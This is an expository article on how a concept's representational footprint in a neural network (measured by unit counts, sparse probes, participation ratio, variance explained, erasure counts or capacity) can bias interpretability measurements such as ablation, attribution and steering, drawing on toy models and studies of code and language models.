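# How the Size of a Concept's Representation Biases Interpretability Results

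## What it means for a concept to occupy much or little of a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, often billions of them, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer just by reading those numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by looking at what happens inside the network while it runs. In much of this work, a researcher chooses a concept, finds the parts of the network that respond to it, alters those parts, and measures how much the output changes.

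A concept here is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour, such as the text being in French, the code containing a loop, or the model being about to refuse a request. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the word more broadly, as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural description in human terms. They add that most research sticks to concepts people can readily understand.

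A handful of a network's elements may carry one concept while thousands carry another. A concept's representational footprint is how much of the network's activity carries it. The question is whether footprint alone can affect interpretability measurements, producing different numbers for two concepts that matter equally to the model because one is concentrated and the other diffuse.

### Units, directions and the tools for reading them

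A unit is one element of the network, usually a neuron, whose value a researcher can read or change. For each token of the input (a word or a piece of one), it outputs a single number, its activation. OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for program code, has 147,456 such neurons, 6,144 in each of its 24 layers. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) searched them for neurons that respond to Python's "for" loop. One set of prompts contained real loops; in another, the word "for" appeared in a string, a comment or a name. Wilam measured each neuron's response to the loop as the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the usual spread of its activations. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest responses the carrier set, which for the loop includes neurons in every layer.

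That rule fixes the size of the set beforehand, so every construct gets 7,373 carriers, whether its response is mostly in fifty neurons or in fifty thousand. Such a set shows where a concept is represented, but not how much of the network it occupies.

Many researchers now look for directions instead of single units. The activations at one place in the network form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a set of weights, such as 0.7 for unit A and 0.7 for unit B. The weighted sum of the activations gives the strength of the concept on a given input. Barez and colleagues describe the idea that concepts correspond to such directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

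It is harder to say how many units a concept has when concepts are represented as directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two concepts each start with their own unit. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both concepts, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Each concept now involves two units instead of one, but still occupies exactly one dimension. Whether the unit count is meaningful depends on where in the network the units are. Inside the blocks that contain Wilam's neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the units are real parts of the computation. In the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, individual units have no special role, and a concept can occupy one dimension while involving every unit.

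A layer may also store more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. This is superposition. In the smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through, a single unit stores two yes-or-no concepts. It reads +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is present or both are. Reading "positive" as the first concept and "negative" as the second goes wrong only when both occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that is one input in 10,000. Giving the unit to one concept and dropping the other would go wrong on one input in 100. Sharing is cheap here because the concepts are rare. (The literature calls such concepts "sparse", meaning rarely present. The word invites confusion with "carried by few units", which is a different property.)

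We know less about how much this happens in large language models than the toy case suggests. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can do so even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

To test whether a layer contains a concept, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the layer's activations. For example, they might record the activations on a thousand French and a thousand English sentences, fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and score it on new sentences. A good score shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where the right apparatus might recover the word from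 the ripples even though the pond represents nothing.

A poor probe score also does not show that a concept is absent. When two concepts share one unit, the best linear readout captures only half of each concept's variation, however rare the concepts are, while the nonlinear rule captures nearly all of it. Probe scores are also a poor measure of the size of a concept's representation. When Wilam trained probes for 164 Python constructs on OpenCoder's residual stream, at least 145 of them reached an accuracy of 0.99 or more at every trained stage tested, so accuracy cannot be used to rank the constructs by size.

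Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept that someone has already named. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and heavy use of latents. A person or another model then labels a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. A latent might respond to the word "bank", but in a larger autoencoder it may split into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks. The number of latents that represent a concept therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size, not only on the original network.

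### Ablation, attribution and steering

Finding a concept is one job and measuring its effect is another. Ablation is the simplest way to do the second. The researcher replaces the activations of some chosen units with zero, or with their average, runs the model again on the same input, and reads a score from the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. The result is a difference:

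effect size = score of the normal run − score of the run with the units removed

Researchers can also ablate a direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Activation patching is a similar method that puts in values from another input instead of zeros. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model receives the prompt "The capital of Germany is", and the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one from a run on the same sentence about France. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information the model uses to answer.

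If ablation has no effect, that does not prove the network wasn't using the concept, since a second pathway may have preserved the behaviour. A large effect may come partly from general damage, because removing any large set of units tends to hurt performance. Wilam therefore compared the effect of removing each carrier set with the effect of removing random sets of the same size.

Running a separate ablation for every unit in a large model is slow, and attribution estimates the results in bulk. The researcher runs the model on a normal input and on an altered one, and computes how steeply the output score rises or falls with each activation. The attribution score is that slope times the difference in activation between the two runs. If a unit's activation is 3 on the normal input and 1 on the altered one, and the output score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the unit's score is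 0.4. Two runs forward and one backward yield scores for every part of the network at once. The price is an assumption that the output responds along a straight line, which fails when units interact. (In a wider usage, attribution also covers methods that score the words of the input. The scores that matter for footprint belong to the network's internal parts.)

Steering adds something to a model's activations, whereas ablation removes something. To steer a model towards refusing requests, a researcher averages its activations over prompts that it refuses and subtracts the average over prompts that it answers. The researcher then multiplies the resulting vector by a chosen strength, adds it to the activations while the model runs, and measures the change in behaviour, such as the share of requests the model refuses. "Steering raised refusals by 40 percentage points" therefore means little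 unless the strength is also reported. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction that switches refusal on and off may be only one of several structures in the network that represent refusal, or only part of one.

### Three ways for a concept to be small

People call a concept "small" in a network for at least three reasons. It may activate only a few units. It may account for little of the variance in the activations, so knowing whether the concept is present is little help in predicting how they vary from input to input. Or it may be rare in the data.

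Few units and little variance often go together. In the clearest demonstration, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of a string of binary inputs. The easy property was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network made no errors on either property when tested on new examples, and its last layer read out each one as a simple yes or no. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations feeding that layer, and the hard one about 5%. More units also responded to the easy property, and it tended to explain more of the activity even among the units that carried the hard one.

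The two can also differ. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies a language model on a task where it has to supply the right person's name, using the latents of a sparse autoencoder as its units. Fifteen latents that responded selectively to names together explained 30.7% of the variance in the activations. The ten latents with the largest activations explained 84%, and one of those alone explained 25%.

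Rarity is the property people most easily mistake for the other two, as an example shows. Suppose a concept is present in one input out of 10,000 and, when present, raises each of 1,000 units by three times that unit's ordinary spread. This is a strong response in many units, but over a random sample of text the concept accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in them, because it is so rarely present. In a test set where half the inputs contain the concept, it accounts for about 69% of the variance in the same units, even though the network and its response to the concept are unchanged.

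So variance explained depends on both the network and the data set. Wilam's prompts remove the effect of rarity during measurement, because every construct gets the same number of prompts however often programmers write it. But a researcher studying a finished model cannot undo the effect of rarity during training. Lampinen and colleagues report that differences in how often properties occur in the training data produce biases much like those between easy and hard properties. A rare concept may therefore end up with a small footprint, but a researcher needs separate evidence that it is rare and that its footprint is small.

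### Why the size of the number matters

Researchers commonly take a bigger number to mean greater importance to the model, and this causes problems. Barez and colleagues note that connections with large attribution scores are "generally considered main contributors" to a behaviour, and that one simple way to map the part of a network responsible for it is to keep the highest-scoring connections. Lampinen and colleagues note that many standard analyses similarly treat variance as a stand-in for a signal's importance.

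The assumption holds up poorly for variance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that 2 of the 768 dimensions of its residual stream held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the 8 highest-variance dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 dimensions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. This experiment shows that the low-variance dimensions matter jointly, but not that the high-variance ones are useless. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) comes closer to showing the latter. Across six models from three families, the location of the variance did not predict what the models needed for next-word prediction, and where variance was most concentrated, the highest-variance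 directions had no causal effect on the output.

These results concern whole sets of directions, most of which nobody has matched to a named concept. Named concepts are a harder case, with three main questions. Does a concept's footprint change the effect size we measure with ablation, attribution or steering, even when its role in the model's behaviour stays the same? If so, does that distort comparisons between concepts, such as rankings of which ones a model relies on most? And does it hide concepts that matter for safety?

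Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model relies on the concepts of refusal and intent to deceive, and removes the fifty highest-scoring units for each. Refusals drop sharply, while the deceptive answers hardly change. The auditor would see this result if an intent to deceive played little part in those answers, but might equally see it if five thousand units carried that intent and only one percent of them had been removed.

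## Ways to measure how large a representation is

If an auditor knew that a model represents refusal with fifty units and deceptive intent with five thousand, they would not compare the effects of removing fifty units from each. But these numbers are hard to get, because researchers measure the size of a concept's representation in at least five ways, and which of two concepts is larger can depend on the measure used.

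Several measures start from the response of each unit, written rᵢ for unit i. This is the unit's average activation when the concept is present minus its average when the concept is absent, usually divided by the typical spread of the unit's activations so that units with small and large activations can be compared.

### Counting the units that respond

The obvious measure is the number of units whose response exceeds some threshold t:

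size = number of units with rᵢ > t

When most people call a concept spread out, they probably mean that many neurons respond to it above some threshold t. The choice of t is arbitrary and strongly affects the count. In *Representational drift in a code model*, a companion to the paper on Python constructs, Wilam (2026) applied several thresholds to the same responses. The resulting sets held 14,424 neurons at one unit of measurement noise and 744 at three units.

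The measured size also depends on how responses are scored. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looks for neurons that track numbers in 17 language models. When it ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, it found only neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily as the number grows. When it used a score that allowed for curved responses, it found hundreds to thousands of neurons in every model that respond most to some middle value.

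Some scores also require a unit to respond to one concept and not to its rivals. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses such a score for human languages. It takes the probability that a neuron is active in each language and keeps the neurons for which one or two languages dominate. English had the fewest such neurons across the models. The paper suggests that this is because English dominated the training data, which made English features broad and distributed. A neuron that responds to English and four other languages does not pass the filter, so the count measures how exclusive a concept's units are and can fall even as the concept's representation spreads over more units.

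*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the same score to programming languages. Its threshold picked out a different number of neurons for each language, which made the languages hard to compare, so the researchers selected the average number for every language. This is reasonable when preparing an ablation, but it discards the differences in size between the languages' representations.

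### The smallest probe that works

A second approach asks how few units are enough to detect the concept. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k units, and the measure is

size = smallest k for which a k-sparse probe reaches a chosen score

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for over 100 features in seven language models. Finding the best k units exactly is slow, since a layer of 6,144 neurons contains about 39 billion sets of three, so they could prove a choice optimal only for small k. For larger k, they started with many units, dropped the ones with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated, going from 256 units down to one.

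The measure works well in one of their cases, where three neurons each respond to the phrase "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identifies the phrase reliably, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from everything else they observed. A threshold count would have included any other neuron that responds to the phrase, even if it added no information.

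The main weakness of measuring size by the smallest probe is that it misses duplicates. If a hundred units carry identical copies of a signal, the probe needs only one, and the other ninety-nine are not counted. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports such duplication in a small language model trained with units that stay between 0 and 1 to make them easier to read. One block in the model's first layer computes a handful of distinct signals, each repeated across roughly 180 units, and each signal has a single unit whose activation correlates with it above 0.9. The smallest probe for such a signal would use about one unit, while counting the units that respond would give about 180.

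The measured size also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for athletes in different sports, so a probe for "athlete" may need several units because "athlete" is a union of narrower concepts. They point out that a probe for "living female soccer player" could likewise need three units, one each for living, female and soccer, without any of them being part of a diffuse code. The measured size also depends on what the probe has to distinguish the concept from. Separating politicians' names from random words is easier than separating them from other political words, so it may need fewer units.

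### The participation ratio

The participation ratio does away with the threshold by weighting each unit by its response:

participation ratio = (Σ rᵢ²)² / Σ rᵢ⁴

If n units respond equally strongly and the rest do not respond at all, the numerator is n²r⁴ and the denominator is nr⁴, so the ratio is n. When responses are unequal, the ratio is lower than the number of responding units. For example, if one unit responds at 3 and nine respond at 1, the ratio is 18² / 90 = 3.6, because the first unit accounts for half of the total squared response. If we draw two units independently, each with probability proportional to its squared response, the probability of drawing the same unit twice is one divided by the participation ratio.

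Doubling every response leaves the ratio unchanged, so it measures how widely a concept is spread, not how strong it is. In large networks, noise can inflate the ratio. If 100 neurons respond at 3 and the remaining 147,356 neurons of OpenCoder each show a spurious response of 0.1, the ratio is 694 instead of 100. Researchers can subtract an estimate of the noise first, but they must then decide again which small responses are real.

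All three measures so far also depend on the choice of units. If a concept's direction lies along one unit, rotating it by 45 degrees towards a second unit takes the participation ratio from 1 to 2, although the concept still occupies a single dimension. (The same formula, with the variances of a layer's principal components in place of the squared responses, is a common estimate of how many dimensions the layer's whole activity occupies. That number describes the layer and not any one concept.)

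### The share of variance

Variance explained does not depend on how the axes are rotated. It is

variance explained = 1 − (variance left after predicting the activations from the concept) / (total variance of the activations)

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) estimates the size of a concept's representation with a linear regression from the concept's value to every unit's activation. It fits the regression on one set of inputs and measures the share of the activations' variance that the regression explains on another, so a concept that predicts nothing can get a slightly negative share.

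They built their data so that the properties they compared were statistically independent. This matters because if two concepts usually occur together, the same variance counts towards both, and the shares can add up to more than 100%. Real concepts are rarely independent. French text and accented letters, for example, tend to occur together.

The number of values a concept can take also affects the result. In transformers that had to answer several questions about a sentence, the identity of the noun in a given role explained much more variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of possible answers. So a comparison favours a concept with fifty values over a yes-or-no concept, even if the network treats both the same way.

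A network may also represent the parts it uses to compute a concept more strongly than the concept itself. For example, one of the hard properties Lampinen and colleagues studied was whether the sum of four binary inputs is odd, which a network can work out through many different intermediate steps. A regression from the final answer misses the variance in those steps, so they repeated the regression using every pattern of the relevant inputs. A large gap in variance between the easy and hard properties remained when the network had learned them together, but the gap vanished when it had learned the hard one first.

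Finally, this measure is a share whose denominator includes everything else in the layer, so a large, unrelated signal shrinks every other concept's share even if their own representations don't change.

### Two concepts that change places

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Concept A raises the activations of 10 units by 6, and concept B raises those of 200 other units by 1. Each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other.

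| Measure | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Units that respond by more than 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
| Units that respond by more than 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Smallest probe with 95% accuracy | 1 unit | 11 units |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 200 |
| Variance explained | 7.9% | 4.4% |

B is twenty times as large as A by participation ratio, but A is nearly twice as large as B by variance explained. A concept present half the time adds r²/4 to the variance of each unit it moves by r, so A adds 10 × 36 / 4 = 90 and B adds 200 × 1 / 4 = 50, out of a total variance of 1,140. A's ten strong units contribute more than B's 200 weak ones because the contribution depends on the square of the response.

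Both figures are correct, since B involves more of the layer's units and A moves the layer's activity further. Which measure matters depends on the analysis. Selecting the fifty units with the largest responses captures all of A's units and at most a quarter of B's. Keeping only the directions with the most variance is more likely to discard B than A. The threshold count depends heavily on the threshold chosen, and B's count falls from 200 units to none as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2.

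### The calibrated concept profile

Much of the trouble with unit counts comes from responses that have no clear scale or stated noise level. In November 2026, Wilam published the calibrated concept profile, which is meant to provide both.

It begins with a program that generates three sets of prompts, drawing names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. For the "for" loop, set A contains real loops and set B contains the bare word, as before, with 720 prompts in each. Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct. Subtracting a neuron's response to B from its response to A removes its response to the word "for" and leaves its response to the loop.

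Set C supplies the scale, in the form of each neuron's ordinary mean μ and ordinary spread σ. Because a neuron may behave differently at a keyword near the start of a prompt than at a variable name near the end, there is a separate μ and σ for each of 20 kinds of position (four classes of token, times five fifths of the prompt). Each activation x at the construct's first token becomes

z = (x − μ) / σ

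and the neuron's entry in the profile is its average z over set A minus its average z over set B. If the spread is 0.3 and the average activations are 1.1 and 0.5, all at the same kind of position, the entry is 2. The neuron responds to the loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than to the bare word.

The noise unit comes from doing the whole thing twice. Wilam's program builds each construct's prompts from eight basic code shapes, then generates a second batch with the same shapes but new names and surroundings. Each batch gives a profile of 147,456 numbers, and the distance between the two is

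d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. The median similarity is 0.986, which makes d about 0.17. Wilam then states the difference between any two profiles as a multiple of d. Since both batches share the same eight shapes, d understates the noise that comes from choosing those shapes, and Wilam estimates that part separately by resampling them. As a further check, Wilam shuffled the labels of sets A and B for 31 constructs. The real profile was typically about 11 times the size that 95% of the shuffled ones stayed below.

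The carrier set is then the 5% of neurons (7,373) with the largest entries. The sets from the two batches overlap by 84%, compared with 5% for two random sets of that size.

Since the set always has the same size, footprint must be read from how much of the response falls inside it:

concentration = Σ rᵢ² over the largest 5% of entries / Σ rᵢ² over all neurons

Concentration ranges from 0.05 for a perfectly even response to 1 for a response confined to the carriers. At the end of training, the "for" loop scores 0.505. It is more diffuse than a typical construct, since the median is about 0.67 both for keywords and for the names of built-in functions and classes. The right baseline for the loop is 0.39, its score in an untrained network with random weights, rather than 0.05. Concentration also does not measure how the response is distributed among the carriers. A response spread evenly over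 50 neurons and one spread evenly over 7,373 would both score 1, although their participation ratios would be 50 and 7,373.

Whether a response grows or shrinks over training can depend on the scale used to measure it. Wilam followed 169 constructs through training and measured the size of each profile as the square root of its summed squared entries. Size rose for 144 constructs when the entries were standardised by dividing by each neuron's spread, but fell for 148 when they were left as raw activations. The spreads were also shrinking, so a response could weaken and still grow relative to them. For the "for" loop, raw size fell from 184.5 to 96.0 between the first and last checkpoints, while standardised size rose from 239.6 to 251.5. Wilam therefore uses the raw form to measure changes in size over training, and the standardised form to decide which neurons carry a construct and how concentrated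 the response is. The two forms are easy to mix up. Wilam's own code at first used the standardised form by mistake, which inflated the apparent effect of a construct's frequency from a factor of 1.2 to 1.9.

The profile still depends on choices made in the analysis. Changing the mix of surrounding code moves the typical profile by about 2.3 noise units, more than redrawing the prompts does. Coarser definitions of "kind of position" produce carrier sets that overlap the original ones by only 73% to 87%. Wilam has applied the method to only one model and one programming language so far.

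### Counting dimensions

Researchers can count the dimensions of the subspace that holds a concept instead of counting units. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a concept with m possible values a subspace of m − 1 dimensions, so a concept with two values has a line and one with three has a plane. They used an existing method for erasing concepts and found that one dimension held a large share of the information about whether an English verb is singular or plural.

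This definition is elegant, but it makes size depend mostly on the labels. Every yes-or-no concept gets one dimension, including A and B in the example above, so the measure cannot rank them by size.

Correlation between concepts can also make a concept's representation look larger than it is. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then determines the number. To remove all information about number from the representation, a researcher would also have to remove the verb's identity, so the dimensions that encode the verb would be counted as part of the representation of number.

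Another option is to count the dimensions that the network's predictions need. Oskin removed the output of a block, put back an approximation built from only r directions, and raised r until the model's predictions recovered. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the block's effect. In layers 9 and 10 it took about 256. Yet in every layer a single pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the block's variance, and restoring one direction at layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the effect. By variance the block looks almost one-dimensional, and by function it has hundreds of dimensions. (Oskin measured the block as a whole and not a named concept, in a single training run of a 125-million-parameter model.)

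### Why the number of erased directions is not a dimension

The most common way to count dimensions for a named concept is iterative erasure. Researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than chance. They use the number of rounds as the concept's dimension. Researchers have reported dozens or hundreds of directions for a single attribute, and have taken large counts as evidence that a concept is distributed.

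Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that this inference fails, with an example that has only two dimensions. Let S and N be independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The concept is whether S is positive, and N is irrelevant. The network's two activations are

X₁ = S + aN, X₂ = N

where a is a constant. Changing a slants the coordinates, which mathematicians call a shear. It destroys no information, since anyone can recover S as X₁ − aX₂.

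With a = 0, the activations are S and N. The probe uses S, and erasure removes it. Only N is left, which carries no information about the concept, so the count is one.

With a = 1, the activations are S + N and N. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels N and leaves S. Erasing this direction leaves only the part at right angles to it, which is proportional to the sum of the two activations, S + 2N. This sum still contains S, so a second probe succeeds. Erasing the second probe's direction leaves nothing, so the count is two. The count is also two for every other nonzero value of a.

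The concept has not become larger, since one weighted sum still gives S exactly and setting only X₁ to zero removes all of S. The count rises because the direction that best reads a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. A change in S moves only X₁, but the probe must also use X₂ to cancel the noise. Removing the probe's direction by orthogonal projection therefore leaves some of S behind.

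The second probe explains less of the variance in the label when the shear, a, is smaller. At a = 1, the first probe explains 64% of the variance and the second about 13%. At a = 0.1, the second explains only 0.6%, which a practical stopping rule would probably ignore. Jin and colleagues tested whether the problem still occurs under realistic conditions by copying a published procedure, in which the target is an angle and each round removes two directions. With 4,000 examples and no shear, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With a = 1, it passed at least two rounds in all 20 runs and averaged 5.75, even though each run was capped at eight rounds.

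They also tested real activations from a video model, using the concept of a hand touching an object. Before any erasure, probes for the concept scored 0.822 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten rounds of erasure lowered the score to 0.665 in the original coordinates, but only to 0.776 in reversibly stretched coordinates. Rotating the coordinates made no difference.

This can be fixed by transforming the definition of a right angle along with the coordinates. For example, two directions can be defined as perpendicular when the activations along them are uncorrelated. In the two-dimensional example, S and N are uncorrelated whatever the shear, so the count stays at one. In a larger test, the concept needed two of eight dimensions. The ordinary count rose from two to eight under every substantial stretch, while the corrected count was always two. But correlations depend on the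 data set, and Jin and colleagues stress that there is no reason to consider this the only correct geometry for a concept.

An erasure count can describe one layer in its own coordinates, provided the researcher states the procedure. It might show that one concept takes more rounds to erase than another in the same layer. The comparison is much weaker evidence when the concepts are in different layers or models, because the difference in counts may come entirely from the coordinates.

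## Why concepts differ in footprint

Some concepts take up more of a network than others partly because a layer has a limited number of dimensions, and training tends to give more of them to the concepts that most reduce the model's errors. Researchers can work out this division exactly in small models. But networks also represent some concepts more strongly than others even when there is room for all of them and all matter equally to the output.

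### How networks divide limited dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that only compresses its input. The input is a list of n numbers, which they call features, and each is zero most of the time. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

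Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the total squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's squared error multiplied by a fixed weight called its importance. In a real model, a feature's importance would correspond to how much representing it accurately improves the model's predictions.

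A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it receives. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The denominator grows when other features' directions overlap with that of feature i. A feature whose direction overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and a feature with no direction has a capacity of 0. The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

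Suppose there are two features and only one dimension, so each feature's direction is a single number. The network can store both features in opposite directions by setting W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, which gives each a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. Or it can drop one feature and give the other the whole dimension.

The best choice depends on how important the features are and how often they occur. Suppose each feature is present in a share p of inputs, independently of the other, and its value when present is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Sharing the dimension gives an average loss of p²(1 + I)/6, because errors occur only when both features are present. Dropping a feature gives an average loss of (p/3 − p²/4) times its importance, because the network's best remaining option is to always output the feature's average.

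| Importance of second feature | Each present in | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping the less important feature | Best capacity for second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% of inputs | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% of inputs | 0.083 | 0.104 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 50% of inputs | 0.458 | 0.104 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5% of inputs | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5% of inputs | 0.0008 | 0.0160 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5% of inputs | 0.0046 | 0.0160 | 1/2 |

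When the features are common, importance determines whether the second one gets none, half or all of the dimension. When they are rare, sharing the dimension is best in all three cases.

With more features, Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total to be divided among them. The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small increment would reduce the loss by less than this amount, and a full dimension if the last increment still reduces the loss by more.

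"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" derives exactly how a network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features divides its dimensions among them. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis, which measures how much of their variation comes from occasional large values and is higher for rare features. If kurtosis is 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. With a kurtosis of 10, six features and three neurons, equally important features get half a dimension each. Doubling the importance of one feature gives it a whole dimension, halving it leaves it with a seventh, and cutting it to below about a third leaves it with nothing. Even if capacity follows importance, it can therefore greatly exaggerate the differences, since an approximately sixfold difference in importance separates a feature that the network ignores from one with a dimension to itself.

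A feature that is rarer than the others gets a smaller share of the dimensions, even though making all the features rarer encourages them to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present in 5% of inputs. The five directions formed a regular pentagon, and each feature had a capacity of 2/5 of a dimension. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved closer to it and left it less room. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution left it out, and the remaining four features formed two pairs, with half a dimension per feature.

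A network can also leave out a feature that is just as important and common as the others. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained larger versions of the network on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with about 50 present at a time. In narrow networks, the features still split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of length close to zero. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. This width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once.

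When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the network was more likely to represent the frequent ones, and they occupied more dimensions. Frequency is less reliably related to the length of a feature's direction. Among the features that the network represented, the more frequent ones had shorter directions because other features interfered with them less. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that frequent features tend to have longer directions, but the lengths in its toy models cluster near zero and one, so the trend may mostly reflect which features the network represents.

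We don't know how well this theory describes large language models. Guo and colleagues point out that some of its predictions match observations, such as the finding that the loss of open-source models falls in inverse proportion to their width. But that finding concerns a model's total error, not how much room any one concept takes up. They suggest using sparse autoencoders to test more of the theory.

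If limited room were the only cause, a large footprint would usually indicate that a concept was useful for reducing the training loss.

### Equal roles, unequal footprints

Concepts can differ in footprint even when they are equally useful. In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, an easy concept explained over 50% of the variance and a hard one about 5%. The easy concept was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The two were statistically independent, each was true half the time, and each had its own output. The last hidden layer had 64 units, and two yes-or-no answers need only two dimensions, so there was enough room for both concepts.

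Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answers about the hard concept by changing the activations along its direction, so the network used the concept despite its small share. They also found that the hard concept's representation relied on fewer units. When they trained a classifier to read each concept from the layer, it weighted the units less evenly for the hard concept.

Before any training, a classifier could already decode the easy concept from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The network learned to output this concept almost at once, but the variance the concept explained kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was improving at the hard concept. In one network examined unit by unit, the units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard concept had earlier carried the most about the easy one. Their response to the easy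 concept increased as they came to encode the hard one.

To test whether learning order caused the gap, the researchers trained some networks on one concept until the networks had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy concept changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard concept narrowed the gap but did not remove it. The hard concept explained more variance at first, but once training on the easy concept began, the easy concept quickly overtook it.

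The rest of the gap has to do with how a network computes a nonlinear concept. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. A network can compute XOR by having one unit detect that at least one input is on and another detect that both are on, then subtracting the second from the first. It can also have one unit detect X without Y and another detect Y without X, then add them. The subtraction method discards which of the two inputs was on, while the addition method discards whether both were on or neither was, so neither pair of activations can be calculated from the other.

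This lowers the variance that the concept explains. If all four combinations of X and Y are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units. The rest comes from the intermediate distinctions the network uses to compute XOR. By contrast, an input explains all the variance in two units that simply copy it.

The regression from every pattern of the relevant inputs counts these intermediate distinctions. Training on the hard concept first closed the gap, and when Lampinen and colleagues combined that training with this regression, the hard concept had a slightly larger footprint than the easy one in some cases.

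### Frequency, output format and other concepts

The prevalence experiment used two easy and two hard concepts, with one of each kind present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%. The networks again learned all four perfectly, but the rarer concepts explained less variance than the common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a common concept in effect receives more updates during training, so the network learns it earlier.

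Part of this result is probably arithmetic, however, because a concept that is rarer in the test data explains less variance. Each concept was as common in the test data as in the training data, so even if the units responded equally strongly to both, the rarer one would contribute only 36% as much variance (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5). Testing both on balanced data would show how much of the difference comes from the network.

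The number of possible answers also affects a concept's footprint. In the transformers that answered questions about sentences, noun identity gained from having many possible values, and so did sentiment. Whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more variance than whether it was in the past or present tense. Each possible answer has its own output, so a concept with more answers gives the network more to distinguish. Consistent with this, image classifiers showed weaker differences between concepts when the researchers replaced ten-way labels with yes-or-no ones.

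Another experiment varied the order in which a transformer reported its answers. The model read a string of letters and then answered eight questions about different parts of it, such as whether a part exactly matched a given sequence. The researchers drew 128 random orders. In the layer just before the output, concepts the model reported earlier generally explained more variance. Order had little effect in the part of the model that reads the input, so the same concept could rank differently depending on where the researchers measured it.

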